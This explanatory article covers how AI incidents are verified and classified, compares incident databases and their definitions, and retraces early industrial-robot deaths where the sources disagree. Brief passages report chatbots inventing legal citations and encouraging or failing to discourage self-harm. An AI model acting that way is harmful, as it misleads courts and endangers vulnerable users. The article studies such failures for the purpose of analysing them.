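# How AI incidents are verified and classified: from early robot deaths to today's incident databases

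## What an incident report claims and how it can be wrong

An AI incident is an event in which, by someone's account, an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm or came close to it. It can be a collision involving a self-driving car, a court filing that cites cases a chatbot made up, or a tax authority's use of a risk model that wrongly marks families as benefit fraudsters. Aviation and computer security have long kept registers of accidents and flaws, and researchers and governments have been building similar registers for AI since the late 2010s. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), which has been public since November 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software to collect entries from news around the world.

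The people who maintain the two collections work mostly from public material such as press articles and rarely see the machine, the logs or the injured person. To judge how reliable an entry is, a reader needs to know exactly what the underlying report claims and which parts of it anyone has checked.

### Four claims in one report

An invented news item might read, "On Monday a robot arm guided by Acme's AI vision software closed on a worker's hand at a depot near Leeds. The worker lost two fingers." It contains four claims: that an event happened, that a particular system was involved, that the system contributed to the harm, and that the harm was as described.

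Even if the depot exists and the arm works there, the report could be wrong in several ways. The worker may have lost two fingers in a car door at home, in which case the reported event didn't happen and the claims about Acme's software are false too. The arm may have closed on the worker's hand while running a fixed program from another firm, and the reporter had seen Acme's logo on the machine next to it. Acme's software may have been running, but a colleague had switched the arm to manual control and was steering it with a joystick, so the software had no part in the injury. Or everything may have happened as reported, except that the worker had only a bruise and took two days off.

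Different evidence settles each of these claims. A witness can establish the event, a maintenance record can show which software ran on the arm, and a hospital note can confirm the injury. Contribution is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened that Monday without the software. The usual approach is the but-for test, which means judging whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) points out that such questions sometimes cannot be answered. A device may have logged too little, or someone may have destroyed the logs, and then even mandatory reporting cannot recover the facts.

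Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, arrived at a similar division after a year of annotating about 100 incidents at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Their framework requires an entity that suffered, a harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, so the mere presence of AI is not enough. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* gives the example of a child who places an expensive call on a phone with a built-in AI assistant, where the assistant had nothing to do with the bill. Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible from intangible harm. An outsider can confirm a broken arm afterwards. The distress of a child who has watched a violent video may be real even if the child never cried, but nobody can verify it later in the same way. Whether psychological harm occurred can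 therefore remain unsettled even when everyone agrees on the other three claims.

Real cases are seldom as simple as the depot. In October 2025 an AI gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County flagged a student who was holding a bag of crisps. According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, school officials recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police came anyway, and four students who are now suing allege that officers handcuffed and searched them. The detector probably passes the but-for test, since police would have had no reason to come without its alert. The harm also depended on human failures, and an official inspector found a fault in how the school delegated authority. So the system contributed to the harm, which is a weaker claim than saying it was to blame. The account of the handcuffing still rests on the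 students' allegations.

### Verification and classification

Verification means checking the four claims, and classification means assigning an event, whether verified or only alleged, to categories such as system, cause, harm and severity. The order matters because whoever classifies a report usually takes its claims as given. If the reporter named the wrong software at the depot, a coder who makes no mistakes will still file the case under machine vision, and every later tally of machine-vision injuries will include it.

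Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes one such case, in which the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist, could not explain how they got there, and denied having used generative AI for that part of the brief. The court did not determine where they came from. Axis Intelligence, which tracks failures of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), nevertheless included the case among 48 documented incidents and listed generative AI in the system column, although its entry correctly reported the denial. Generative AI may well have been the source, since chatbots are known for inventing citations and a denial does not prove that AI was absent. But the attribution is a guess, and anyone who sorts the table by that column will count it as a fact.

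Some classification schemes let annotators record uncertainty. Annotators who apply CSET's harm categories to the AI Incident Database can answer "maybe" when the link between the technology and the harm is unclear. In another taxonomy, which covers the causes of failures, annotators mark each annotation as known or potential. Classification also produces errors that fact-checking would not correct. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and worked examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience to the same text.

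### Incident, hazard and near miss

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. In the OECD's definition, from Perset and Aranda's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

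The AIID distinguishes incidents from issues. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and "where an AI system is implicated". An issue, which is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard, is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) had proposed this second category because the database was accumulating reports that fitted no existing category. For example, the editors had at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints but knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. Computer security offered a model, since engineers there register a vulnerability without waiting for someone to exploit it.

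A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. If the arm near Leeds swings toward a worker and a colleague cuts the power in time, Atherton and McGregor count that as an incident. If the arm detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while Hoffmann and Frase classify them as a type of issue.

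| What happened | AIID | OECD | CSET framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | Incident | Incident | Harm event |
| Only an outside intervention prevented harm | Incident | Hazard | Near miss, a kind of harm issue |
| Harm could occur, but no such event is known | Issue | Hazard | Harm issue |

Two people who sort the same hundred events by these rules can therefore report different numbers of incidents without disagreeing about a single fact.

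The AIID's definition of an incident includes the word "alleged", which the OECD's lacks. An AIID entry can therefore be accurate even if the event never happened, provided that somebody publicly alleged it and the editors summarised the allegation fairly. Atherton and McGregor write that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", and that an implicated system is not necessarily defective, nor its developer necessarily a lawbreaker. A count of AIID incidents is a count of allegations that met the editors' inclusion test. It can fall when later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved and the editors reclassify or remove the record. McGregor and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted definitions that could handle uncertain and incomplete reports. If the archive included only cases settled by a court or an investigator, it would stay nearly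 empty.

Entries in the OECD's monitor are also allegations, although the OECD's definition is worded more strictly, requiring that harm actually occurred and not mentioning allegations. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the OECD does not independently verify the articles on which the entries are based, so the monitor cannot ensure that events meet the definition.

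### Four defects in the public record

An apocryphal case is a widely repeated story of an event that did not happen, or that nobody can trace to a source. The Leeds accident would be one if every version cited another version and none could be traced to a depot. A misattribution credits a real event to the wrong system, cause, person or date, as when Acme is blamed for another firm's program. People can also generalise wrongly from a true case. For example, a worker really did lose two fingers to Acme's arm, but a columnist concludes from this that such arms maim people every week. Some true cases never enter the record because the depot pays the worker and nobody outside hears of the accident.

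Checking reports one at a time exposes apocryphal cases and misattributions. It doesn't catch wrong generalisation, where all four claims are true but the inference drawn from them is faulty, and it misses events that nobody reported.

The number of unrecorded events is unknown but may be large. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September 2026 that leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. A recent entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page is numbered 1697. The two figures measure different things, since a security incident inside a company may not have harmed anyone, but the gap is wide. Some definitions also exclude hidden cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes the definition used by AIAAIC, another public repository of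 AI incidents and controversies, which covers only an event "that becomes public". Atherton and McGregor expect their own archive to contain too much from wealthy countries, prominent companies and the English-language press, and too little of what happens inside private organisations.

### What a single case can prove

One true case is enough to show that something is possible. If Acme had assured its customers that the arm cannot close on a human hand, the Leeds accident would prove the assurance false, however many shifts passed without an accident. An anecdote, meaning a single account that nobody has checked against independent evidence, is proof only if it is true, so verification matters most when a case is the only one of its kind. Even a true case shows only what one version of a product did in one setting, and AI products can change substantially under the same name.

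It cannot show how often the thing happens. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three quantities that a raw count of reports mixes together. One is exposure, the amount of use or contact that gives harm a chance to occur. The others are the frequency of harm per unit of exposure and the propensity of people to notice and report it. In simplified form:

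reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

In a hypothetical year, arms of this type work a million hours and the press reports ten crushed hands. If the press reports every injury, the rate is one injury per 100,000 hours. If it reports only one in a hundred, there are a thousand injuries, or one per 1,000 hours. The ten reports are consistent with both rates, and verifying every detail in them would not show which rate is correct.

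Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They asked how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them, when a user had come for support. They found two matching entries in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025, of which six concerned individual people and the rest were safety tests or composite stories. For the totals, they used estimates of user numbers and figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT.

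| Estimated US conversations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| User sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, total harmful responses rose by about two thirds while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the archive would have seen six times as many entries and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user. The estimates are rough, but they give an order of magnitude, which a dozen entries could not. They extend ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and when Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, they gave a weight of only 59 per cent to the reading that use grew while risk per conversation fell. The estimates also count harmful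 responses, whereas most of the individual press cases were about deaths.

### The kinds of record

Most of the evidence on AI incidents comes from five kinds of record, which differ in how many of the four claims their makers can check. Investigators who visit the site of a death can examine the machine and question witnesses, but they cover only a small number of cases. Compulsory accident reports cover many more events. They come from employers and manufacturers, who know which machine was running but may have something to lose by saying so. The editors of press archives compare what others have published. Automated news monitors process far more articles than any editor could read, with no check beyond the text of the articles. Investigators with access to a system's logs can reconstruct what the software did step by step, which is often the best evidence of contribution, but only if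 someone kept the logs and is willing or obliged to hand them over.

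## How safety agencies investigated early robot deaths on site

On 21 July 1984, at a die-casting plant in Michigan, an industrial robot pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel pole. He died in hospital five days later. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency within the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), sent three people to the plant. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), published in the CDC's weekly bulletin, called his death the first documented robot-related fatality in the United States that NIOSH knew of.

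The robot repeated a 27-step program about once a minute, so it was not AI in today's sense. But the investigators had to settle the same four claims as anyone who checks an AI incident, and they could do so with the machine in front of them.

### From the coroner to the factory

NIOSH investigated the death under its Fatal Accident Circumstances and Epidemiology (FACE) programme. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the programme was meant to collect data on a sample of similar fatal accidents, then identify and rank the factors that raise the risk of death at work. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986), a journal article by three NIOSH researchers, explains that the county coroner reported the death to a voluntary scheme. Coroners and medical examiners use the scheme to tell the Consumer Product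 Safety Commission, another federal agency, about deaths that involve products, and the Commission passes workplace cases on to NIOSH. A coroner outside the scheme might have filed the same death as an ordinary factory accident.

NIOSH staff then telephoned the company's president, its director of manufacturing, and the state officials who enforce workplace safety rules. The state had already done its own investigation, and the NIOSH staff stressed that their visit was for research. Sanderson and colleagues write that the visit would have been impossible without the employer's voluntary cooperation. None of NIOSH's texts on the case names the company or the dead man, and none reports what the state inspectors concluded. An employer who expects no penalty or publicity has less reason to hide things from investigators. But this employer could have refused the visit, and its managers were among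 the investigators' main sources.

The team consisted of an epidemiologist, a safety engineer and a mechanical engineer. They visited on 23 and 24 August, about a month after the accident. The director of manufacturing briefed them on the company's production, training, injury statistics and use of robots. They then inspected the accident site and the plant's other automated casting machine while the robots were running, and recorded both on 35 mm slides and videotape. They interviewed several operators, the man who had found the victim, the foreman on duty that day and the president of the local union. They also interviewed the coroner, the ambulance and fire crews, and the city dispatcher who handled the emergency call. Managers and the union might have had opposite reasons to slant their accounts. The rescuers had little reason to do so, but they had seen only the end of the incident.

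### What the team established

The robot was a hydraulic Unimate that the company had bought second-hand and fitted into an existing production line. It took each casting out of the die-cast machine, dipped it into a tank to cool, and placed it in a press that trimmed the edges. A safety rail ran along two sides of the work envelope, the space the robot's moving parts could reach. The rail's gate had an electrical interlock, a switch meant to stop the robot when someone opened the gate.

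However, the rail did not close off the space. NIOSH's summary report describes a 32-inch (81 cm) gap between the gate and the die-cast machine, and a 19-inch (48 cm) gap between the far end of the rail and the trim press. The first gap is about as wide as a doorway, and anyone who walked through it would have bypassed the interlock.

The company had a four-inch-thick steel "safety pole" inside the robot's range of movement to stop the arm from swinging too far if the controls failed. But the back end of the robot also moved, and it came close enough to the pole to trap a person.

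The operator of the next machine could not see the workstation, but he heard an air hose hiss steadily for 10 to 15 minutes, stopped work and went to look. The victim was slumped but upright between the right rear of the robot and the pole. The robot had stalled against his body and was still pressing on his chest. Other workers tried several times to move it with its teach pendant, the hand-held control that programmers use, but failed. Someone fetched a second pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free him. The fire department arrived about a minute after resuscitation began. NIOSH does not explain why the first pendant failed or estimate how long the release took, although either could have affected the man's chances of survival.

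The full extent of the man's injuries remained unknown because his family refused an autopsy. The coroner found no outward signs of crushing, X-rays of his bones and organs showed nothing abnormal, and an alcohol test was negative. The recorded cause of death was necrosis of the brain after his heart and breathing had stopped. It is still hard to doubt that the robot contributed to his death, given where his workmates found him and what the robot was doing to his chest.

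### What the co-workers supposed

NIOSH reports no witness to the man's entry, so nobody could tell the team why he went in. Several co-workers believed he had been cleaning up scrap metal, because he had an air gun with him. Its hose was attached outside the envelope but long enough to reach any part of the floor inside. They also said they had seen him in there before with the robot running and had warned him about it.

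According to CDC's report, another employee usually cleared the floor and did it with the robot on hold, which weakens the cleaning theory. The theory may well be right, but the investigators' only evidence for it was an air gun and the opinion of people who knew the victim.

### Four accounts of one visit

NIOSH's researchers described the case in print at least four times. The catalogue record for NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* (1984) dates the report to September 1984 and marks it as not peer reviewed. NIOSH published an alert that December, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), addressed to company managers, trade journal editors, robot designers and safety inspectors. The CDC bulletin followed in March 1985 and the journal article in 1986. All four accounts agree on the core facts but differ in which details they include and how firmly they state them.

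| | Summary report | Alert | CDC bulletin | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How he got in | Over or through the rail, or through a gap | Apparently over, through or around the rail | Probably over, under or around the rail | Over or through the rail, or through a gap |
| Size of the gaps | 32 and 19 inches | Not given | Not given | 32 and 19 inches |
| Why he went in | Uncertain | "Presumably" to clean up scrap | Unknown | Uncertain |
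| Main explanation | His behaviour may have been the major factor | Workers fail to recognise all the hazards | Overconfidence, a weak barrier and an unnoticed trap | His behaviour may have been the major factor |
| Effect of the fence put up afterwards | Entry impossible | Not mentioned | Entry further restricted | Entry more difficult |

Some of the differences are small. The summary report gives only the time of the man's entry, about 1 p.m., while the CDC bulletin adds that someone found him at about 1.15. These times are consistent, since the neighbour had heard the hose for 10 to 15 minutes. There was no known witness to the entry, so the earlier time may have been estimated from how long the noise lasted. The training course ended on 1 July, so the alert's figure of three weeks before the accident is correct, and the bulletin's "approximately 1 month" is imprecise.

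The bulletin also says that NIOSH investigated "at the request of the medical examiner". In the summary report and the journal article, the examiner only notified the Commission, and NIOSH chose the case for its study. These accounts may both be true, but a reader of the bulletin would think that a local official had asked for help, and would not learn that the case had come through a product-safety scheme and been selected for a research programme.

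The omission of the gaps matters more, because the alert was the text meant to reach other factories, where managers might have had similar gaps to close. According to the alert, the entry point in the rail had an interlock, and the man apparently climbed over, through or around the rail. "Around" may refer to the gaps, but few readers would guess from it that there was an opening as wide as a doorway. They would more likely picture a man getting past a closed barrier.

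### How far the operator's behaviour explains the death

There is good evidence that the man took a risk he had been warned against. He had just completed a week's course that warned against entering the robot's envelope while it was running, and his colleagues had repeated the warning. The robot could not have pinned him if he had stayed outside that afternoon, so his behaviour was a but-for cause of the accident.

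Sanderson and colleagues write that the pole, installed as a safety device, had created a "lethal pinch point". Without the pole, the back of the robot would have had nothing at that spot to press the worker against. They add that the pinch point was lethal because the robot went on pushing to finish its programmed movement. One American manufacturer had already developed a system that reversed the robot when it met an unexpected obstruction. A complete fence would have closed the gaps, but it is less certain to have prevented the death because, as Sanderson and colleagues concede, a determined worker can climb a fence.

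NIOSH calls one of these factors "major" without explaining how it ranked them, though it hedges the conclusion with "may". The FACE programme hoped to rank factors by comparing many deaths, which is impossible with a single death.

The recommendations give a different impression of where the problem lay.

| Number of recommendations | Design | Training | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary report, September 1984 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
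| Alert, December 1984 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The first list has more items on training than on anything else, although its first items are fences in place of rails and a warning about free-standing posts. By December, most of the advice concerned workplace layout. NIOSH asked for gates that stop the robot, sensors as a backup, barriers around posts, more clearance, and floor markings that show how far each part of the robot can move. Sanderson and colleagues later advised against safety posts altogether.

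These lists are consistent with the conclusion about behaviour, because a worker's decision can be the largest single cause of an accident even when the fence is the easiest thing to change. But a manager who read only that conclusion could have sent everyone for more training and left the pole in place.

It is also unclear what kind of behaviour this was. The CDC bulletin suggests overconfidence. The alert puts it down to ignorance, stating that the man "apparently presumed" that the area behind the arm was safe. Sanderson and colleagues consider boredom and the possibility that workers come to treat robots as teammates, since the victim had nicknamed his robot "Robby". These are all guesses about what he was thinking, and they point to different faults. He was reckless if he knew that the back of the robot could crush him, but otherwise he missed a hazard that, by Sanderson and colleagues'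 account, the management had missed too. The second seems at least as likely, since the people who installed the pole had not seen the danger.

Safety bodies in those years often blamed workers while also advising designers. In May 1985 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, attributed most robot accidents to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. It also asked designers to add features that would keep people and robots from straying into each other's space. It cited a 1981 death in Japan.

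### The inquiry into Kenji Urada's death

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker, died in July 1981 at the Akashi plant of Kawasaki Heavy Industries in western Japan. The Labour Standards Bureau of Hyogo prefecture, the local office responsible for working conditions, investigated the accident and released details that December. *Homicidial robot* (2020), a blog post that seems to reproduce the start of a British newspaper report from that month, gives the bureau's account. The bureau said Urada had entered a prohibited area around the robot to repair it, and its work arm pinned him against a gear-cutting machine.

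Fujimori (藤森) describes the accident somewhat differently in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a later Japanese study of the country's special rules for industrial robots. In this account, Urada was inspecting and servicing equipment around the robot after something had gone wrong. The arm pressed him in the back, and he died of ruptured internal organs. Fujimori treats the case as typical of accidents in which a worker steps in to deal with a stoppage and the robot suddenly resumes its normal work. Fujimori does not mention the prohibited area, which the newspaper version stresses. The two accounts conflict only on whether Urada was repairing the robot itself or a machine next to it, but the newspaper version suggests that he broke a rule, while Fujimori's suggests that the robot moved without warning.

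The Japanese government responded with binding rules. When Urada died, its safety regulations contained nothing specific to industrial robots, and the labour ministry judged the general machinery rules inadequate. In 1983 it added four articles. Where contact with a running robot could endanger workers, employers now had to put up a fence or enclosure or take equivalent measures, such as installing light-beam sensors or posting someone to keep others out. They normally had to stop the robot for cleaning, inspection and repair, and separate rules covered work that required it to keep running. Workers who programmed or inspected robots had to receive special training. In Michigan, by contrast, NIOSH issued recommendations, and the employer put up a fence after the accident on its own initiative.

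### Five deaths and five common features

Sanderson and colleagues compared the Michigan death with four in Japan and found five features common to all of them. They took the Japanese cases from a 1983 article in the American magazine *National Safety News* and had not investigated those deaths themselves. Three of the four closely match accidents that the Japanese government researchers Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues described in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (1982). That paper gives details that the American summaries leave out, and some of them do not fit the five features well.

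| Common feature, according to Sanderson and colleagues | Michigan | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Victim was experienced and trained in robot work | 15 years in die casting, one week's robot course | The short descriptions do not mention it |
| Victim went in to put right a perceived problem | Co-workers' guess | Fits a man removing a defective part; doubtful for a man at a welding robot |
| Victim violated a safety measure, knowingly or not | Trained and warned to stay out | One climbed a safety fence; at the welding robot, somebody else pressed start |
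| Robot struck from behind | No known witness | Fits two of the three accidents that Kawaguchi and colleagues describe |
| Robot pushed or crushed victim against other equipment | Steel pole | Other equipment named in three of four cases |

The welding robot case is the clearest mismatch with the American list. According to Kawaguchi and colleagues, the victim had stepped into the machine's positioning area to explain the robot to two coworkers, and an operator pressed the start button without checking that he was clear. If this is the death on the list, the man was not trying to fix anything.

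The list may count one death twice. In its first case, which sounds like Urada's, a robot pushed a repairman into a grinding machine after he climbed a safety fence. In its third, a worker reactivated a robot before he was out of the way, and it crushed him against an "industrial planer". Kawaguchi and colleagues describe what looks like the same accident as the third case, but they call the machine a shaving machine, a type often used to finish gears. Urada died against a machine that cut gears, so the third case may also be his. This is only a suspicion, because neither text names the victims. If it is correct, the list describes four deaths rather than five. The CDC bulletin had mentioned only two Japanese deaths.

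Sanderson and colleagues found the similarities striking and suggested that they might predict the circumstances of future deaths, but noted that there were only five cases. Even five well-documented cases would have been a weak basis for prediction. The investigators had no comparison group of workers whom robots had not hurt. If nearly everyone who works near robots is experienced and trained, nearly everyone who dies near one will be too, so the victims' experience doesn't show whether experience affects the risk. Chance can also produce similarities in so few cases. A feature present in just 55 per cent of all robot deaths would appear in all five cases of a random sample about one time in twenty. These five were the deaths that somebody had written up, not a random sample.

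Five cases are enough to show that robots can kill people, including those who know the machine, by pressing them against nearby equipment. Even one reliable case would have justified checking every robot for places where this could happen.

Later evidence matches part of the pattern. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed robot accidents in Japan and found that the most common cause was people entering the working area for maintenance and inspection. But the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* reported that a Labour Ministry official told the Associated Press in 1987 of ten deaths over nine years, six of which involved unexpected movements, such as a robot turning left instead of right. Unexpected movement is not among the five features. Kawaguchi and colleagues had already centred their analysis on it. In their three cases, they wrote, workers entered the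 danger area while the robot was still, and it started without their knowledge. They argued that robots should detect people and react safely, so that workers would no longer be solely responsible for avoiding accidents.

### A later investigation with video

By 2001 Michigan had its own FACE investigators, who worked with more records than the 1984 team had. On 19 January of that year, a robot killed a 29-year-old man at a plastics factory. *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, the report by the state programme (MIFACE), describes how the robot travelled along a frame on top of a moulding machine to collect finished parts. The man had climbed up and put his head in its path.

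The investigators learned of the death the same day through the state safety agency's 24-hour reporting line. One of them visited the factory 17 days later with the agency's compliance officer, and MIFACE later returned to learn more about the robot and talk to employees. The investigators also obtained the death certificate, autopsy results, the police report, the state agency's narrative and a video. Cameras the company used to monitor the machine's production cycle had recorded the man looking into the machine through its closed gate for about 12 seconds, leaving, and reappearing on top of it about 20 seconds later. In the 1984 Michigan case, the investigators had only a hissing hose to help them reconstruct the minutes before the victim was found.

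MIFACE did not think the man had PCP in his system, although a urine test in the autopsy was positive for the drug. His blood contained none, and MIFACE pointed out that some cough medicines cause the same urine result. Without the blood test, PCP could easily have been blamed for the accident.

His death matches only some of the five features. He had been told to keep away from the machine when it was running automatically, and the robot crushed him against fixed equipment. But the robot struck him from the side, he had worked there for four months, and the company had given its employees no training specific to robot safety. The company had also left the robot's path unguarded and had not done a risk assessment. The state agency issued no citations. As MIFACE explained, Michigan did not routinely require employers to follow the industry's voluntary robot standard, so the lack of a citation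 did not mean the machine was properly guarded.

The man's motive remained uncertain even with the video. The report's summary describes him as "apparently looking for tools" that he had borrowed and may have left in the machine. In January 2003, MIFACE added a note that this explanation was "only speculation", drawn from statements in the police report and conversations at the company.

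## Which robot death was the first, and why the record disagrees

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker, died in an automated parts store at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, in January 1979. Kenji Urada died two and a half years later, but for a long time he was usually named as the first person killed by a robot. The science news site Physorg.com still called him the "first recorded victim" in *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (2009). NIOSH identified the first death in the United States as that of the die-casting operator who died in Michigan in July 1984, although a Michigan jury had awarded Williams's family $10 million less than a year before that accident.

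All three deaths happened, and only their order is disputed. Enough court opinions, wire reports and retellings survive to show how the dispute arose.

### What happened at Flat Rock

The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report of the verdict, describes a five-storey machine that stored and retrieved castings on racks. It used one-ton carts on rubber wheels, with mechanical arms that moved the castings on and off the shelves. According to trial testimony, the machine had been giving workers apparently wrong figures for the parts in stock, and someone asked Williams to climb up and get some parts. The family's lawyers also said the machine had been too slow. While Williams was on the rack, one of the mechanical arms hit him in the head.

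The Michigan Court of Appeals described the accident differently. According to *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Sullivan, 1987), Williams had gone to find out what was wrong on the third level of the robotic storage area when a transfer vehicle hit him from behind and crushed him.

Most people now learn about the case from short popular accounts, such as Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* and an article on the educational website HowStuffWorks.

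| | Date in January 1979 | Why he climbed up | What hit him |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Michigan Daily | 25 | To get parts, because the stock figures seemed wrong | Arm of a one-ton cart, on the head |
| Sullivan | 26 | To investigate a malfunction | Transfer vehicle, from behind |
| Guinness World Records | 25 | To get parts, because the robot was slow | Arm of a "production-line robot", on the head |
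| Computer History Museum | 25 | To get a part, because the robot was slow | Robot's arm, on the head |
| HowStuffWorks | 25 | To count parts, because the readings were false | Robot arm, on the head |

The reasons given for Williams's climb conflict less than they seem to. A machine that miscounts its stock is malfunctioning, and a man who goes up to find castings may also have to count them. But two of the popular versions keep the lawyers' remark about speed and omit the testimony that the machine gave wrong figures, so they attribute his death to people's impatience with a slow machine.

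The date is harder to settle. A court opinion would normally be more reliable than a newspaper. But the appeal was about who should pay, which didn't depend on whether Williams died on a Thursday or a Friday, so nobody had much reason to check. A night shift could also explain a difference of one day. The popular versions agree with each other, but this adds little evidence because they probably all go back to press coverage of the trial. A death certificate would settle the date.

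Williams is said to have lain dead for 30 minutes, with the robot still working, before anyone found him. This detail appears in neither the Associated Press report nor the court opinions. HowStuffWorks credits it to Knight-Ridder, an American newspaper group, so it may well come from a reporter who covered the trial. By January 2026 the story had made it into an IBTimes UK headline, *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him*.

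### What the courts decided

Michigan's workers' compensation law largely shields employers from damages claims over workplace injuries. That is probably why the family's case centred on the manufacturer, the Unit Handling Systems division of Litton, and why the public story is about a faulty machine rather than how Ford supervised its staff. The jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of an implied warranty.

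Popular accounts usually report only the $10 million verdict. Litton settled for less, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in the same dispute, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989). In the settlement, Litton did not admit negligence or concede that the verdict was proper.

Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford. It alleged that Ford had promised to send its workers for training and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on, and had done neither for Williams. Litton's reference to a lockout system is hard to reconcile with the family's claim, repeated by the Computer History Museum, that the robot had no safety mechanisms. Both courts ruled for Ford, holding that a manufacturer sued for its own fault could not recover the money from the employer unless the employer had expressly agreed to pay. So no court decided whether Ford had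 failed to train Williams or had left the lockout off, although Sullivan noted that the trial evidence had not supported Litton's position that Ford alone was to blame.

### Why NIOSH missed the case

In March 1985 the CDC bulletin called the 1984 death the first documented case in the United States, "based on information available to NIOSH". A year later, the journal article by Sanderson and colleagues called it the "first publicly documented" case, without that qualification. The bulletin's wording fairly described what NIOSH knew, but the article's claim is wrong if Williams's machine was a robot, because newspapers had reported his death as a robot killing in August 1983.

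The case was still open when NIOSH began its inquiry. On 14 July 1984, a week before the die-casting accident, Ford had asked the trial court to throw out Litton's claim. But NIOSH had heard of the 1984 death from a coroner, and its researchers knew of the Japanese deaths from a safety magazine's July 1983 issue, which appeared the month before the verdict. Neither source would have led them to a lawsuit over a 1979 accident. The wire report, at least as The Michigan Daily printed it, did not describe Williams's death as a first of any kind, so a safety researcher who saw it might not have realised its importance.

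The omission affected how NIOSH's researchers interpreted the 1984 death. Sanderson and colleagues found it ironic that the death had occurred at a small supplier rather than in a car plant, where most robots were. They suggested that small firms might be more likely to buy used robots, fit them into old production lines and neglect written safety rules. They may have been right about small firms, but an earlier victim had worked for Ford, in a system Litton had designed and built for the company.

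NIOSH eventually changed its account. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study by a NIOSH researcher, places the first American robot death at a car plant in 1979. It does not mention that the agency had earlier said otherwise. The study's source for the 1979 death is a 2019 summary on service robots from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, although two published court opinions were available.

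Layne also introduces new errors into cases that safety agencies had investigated. Layne writes that the robot's arm struck the die-casting operator, but NIOSH's team had found that he was pinned by the robot's back end, which workers tended to overlook. Layne states as fact that the man who died at a Michigan plastics factory in 2001 was "looking for recently used maintenance tools", but the state investigators had labelled this explanation speculation.

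Meanwhile, people kept repeating the old claim. *Anniversary of First Human Killed by a Robot*, a post by a forum user called The Feature Creep (2006), marked 21 July as the date of the first recorded death. The text of the post limits the claim to the United States, but the title doesn't.

### Whether Williams's machine was a robot

NIOSH's researchers might have known about Williams and left him out because they did not consider the machine a robot. Sanderson and colleagues quote the Robot Institute of America, a trade association, which defined a robot as a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator" that moves materials, parts, tools or special devices through variable programmed motions and performs a variety of tasks.

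Williams's machine moved parts and presumably varied its motions to reach different shelves. If the Associated Press was right about the arms, the machine also had manipulators. It is doubtful that it was multi-functional, since the only jobs anyone mentions are storing and fetching castings. If what hit him was just a vehicle, as the appeal court's wording suggests, the machine was closer to a driverless forklift. The judges called the system "robotic", but they did not have to define the word to decide the case.

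The definition may explain the omission, but this is an inference, and it seems more likely that Sanderson and colleagues did not know about the death. They wanted manufacturers, users and agencies to agree on one definition of a robot so that they could count accidents properly. If Sanderson and colleagues had excluded a well-publicised death because of the definition, they would probably have said so.

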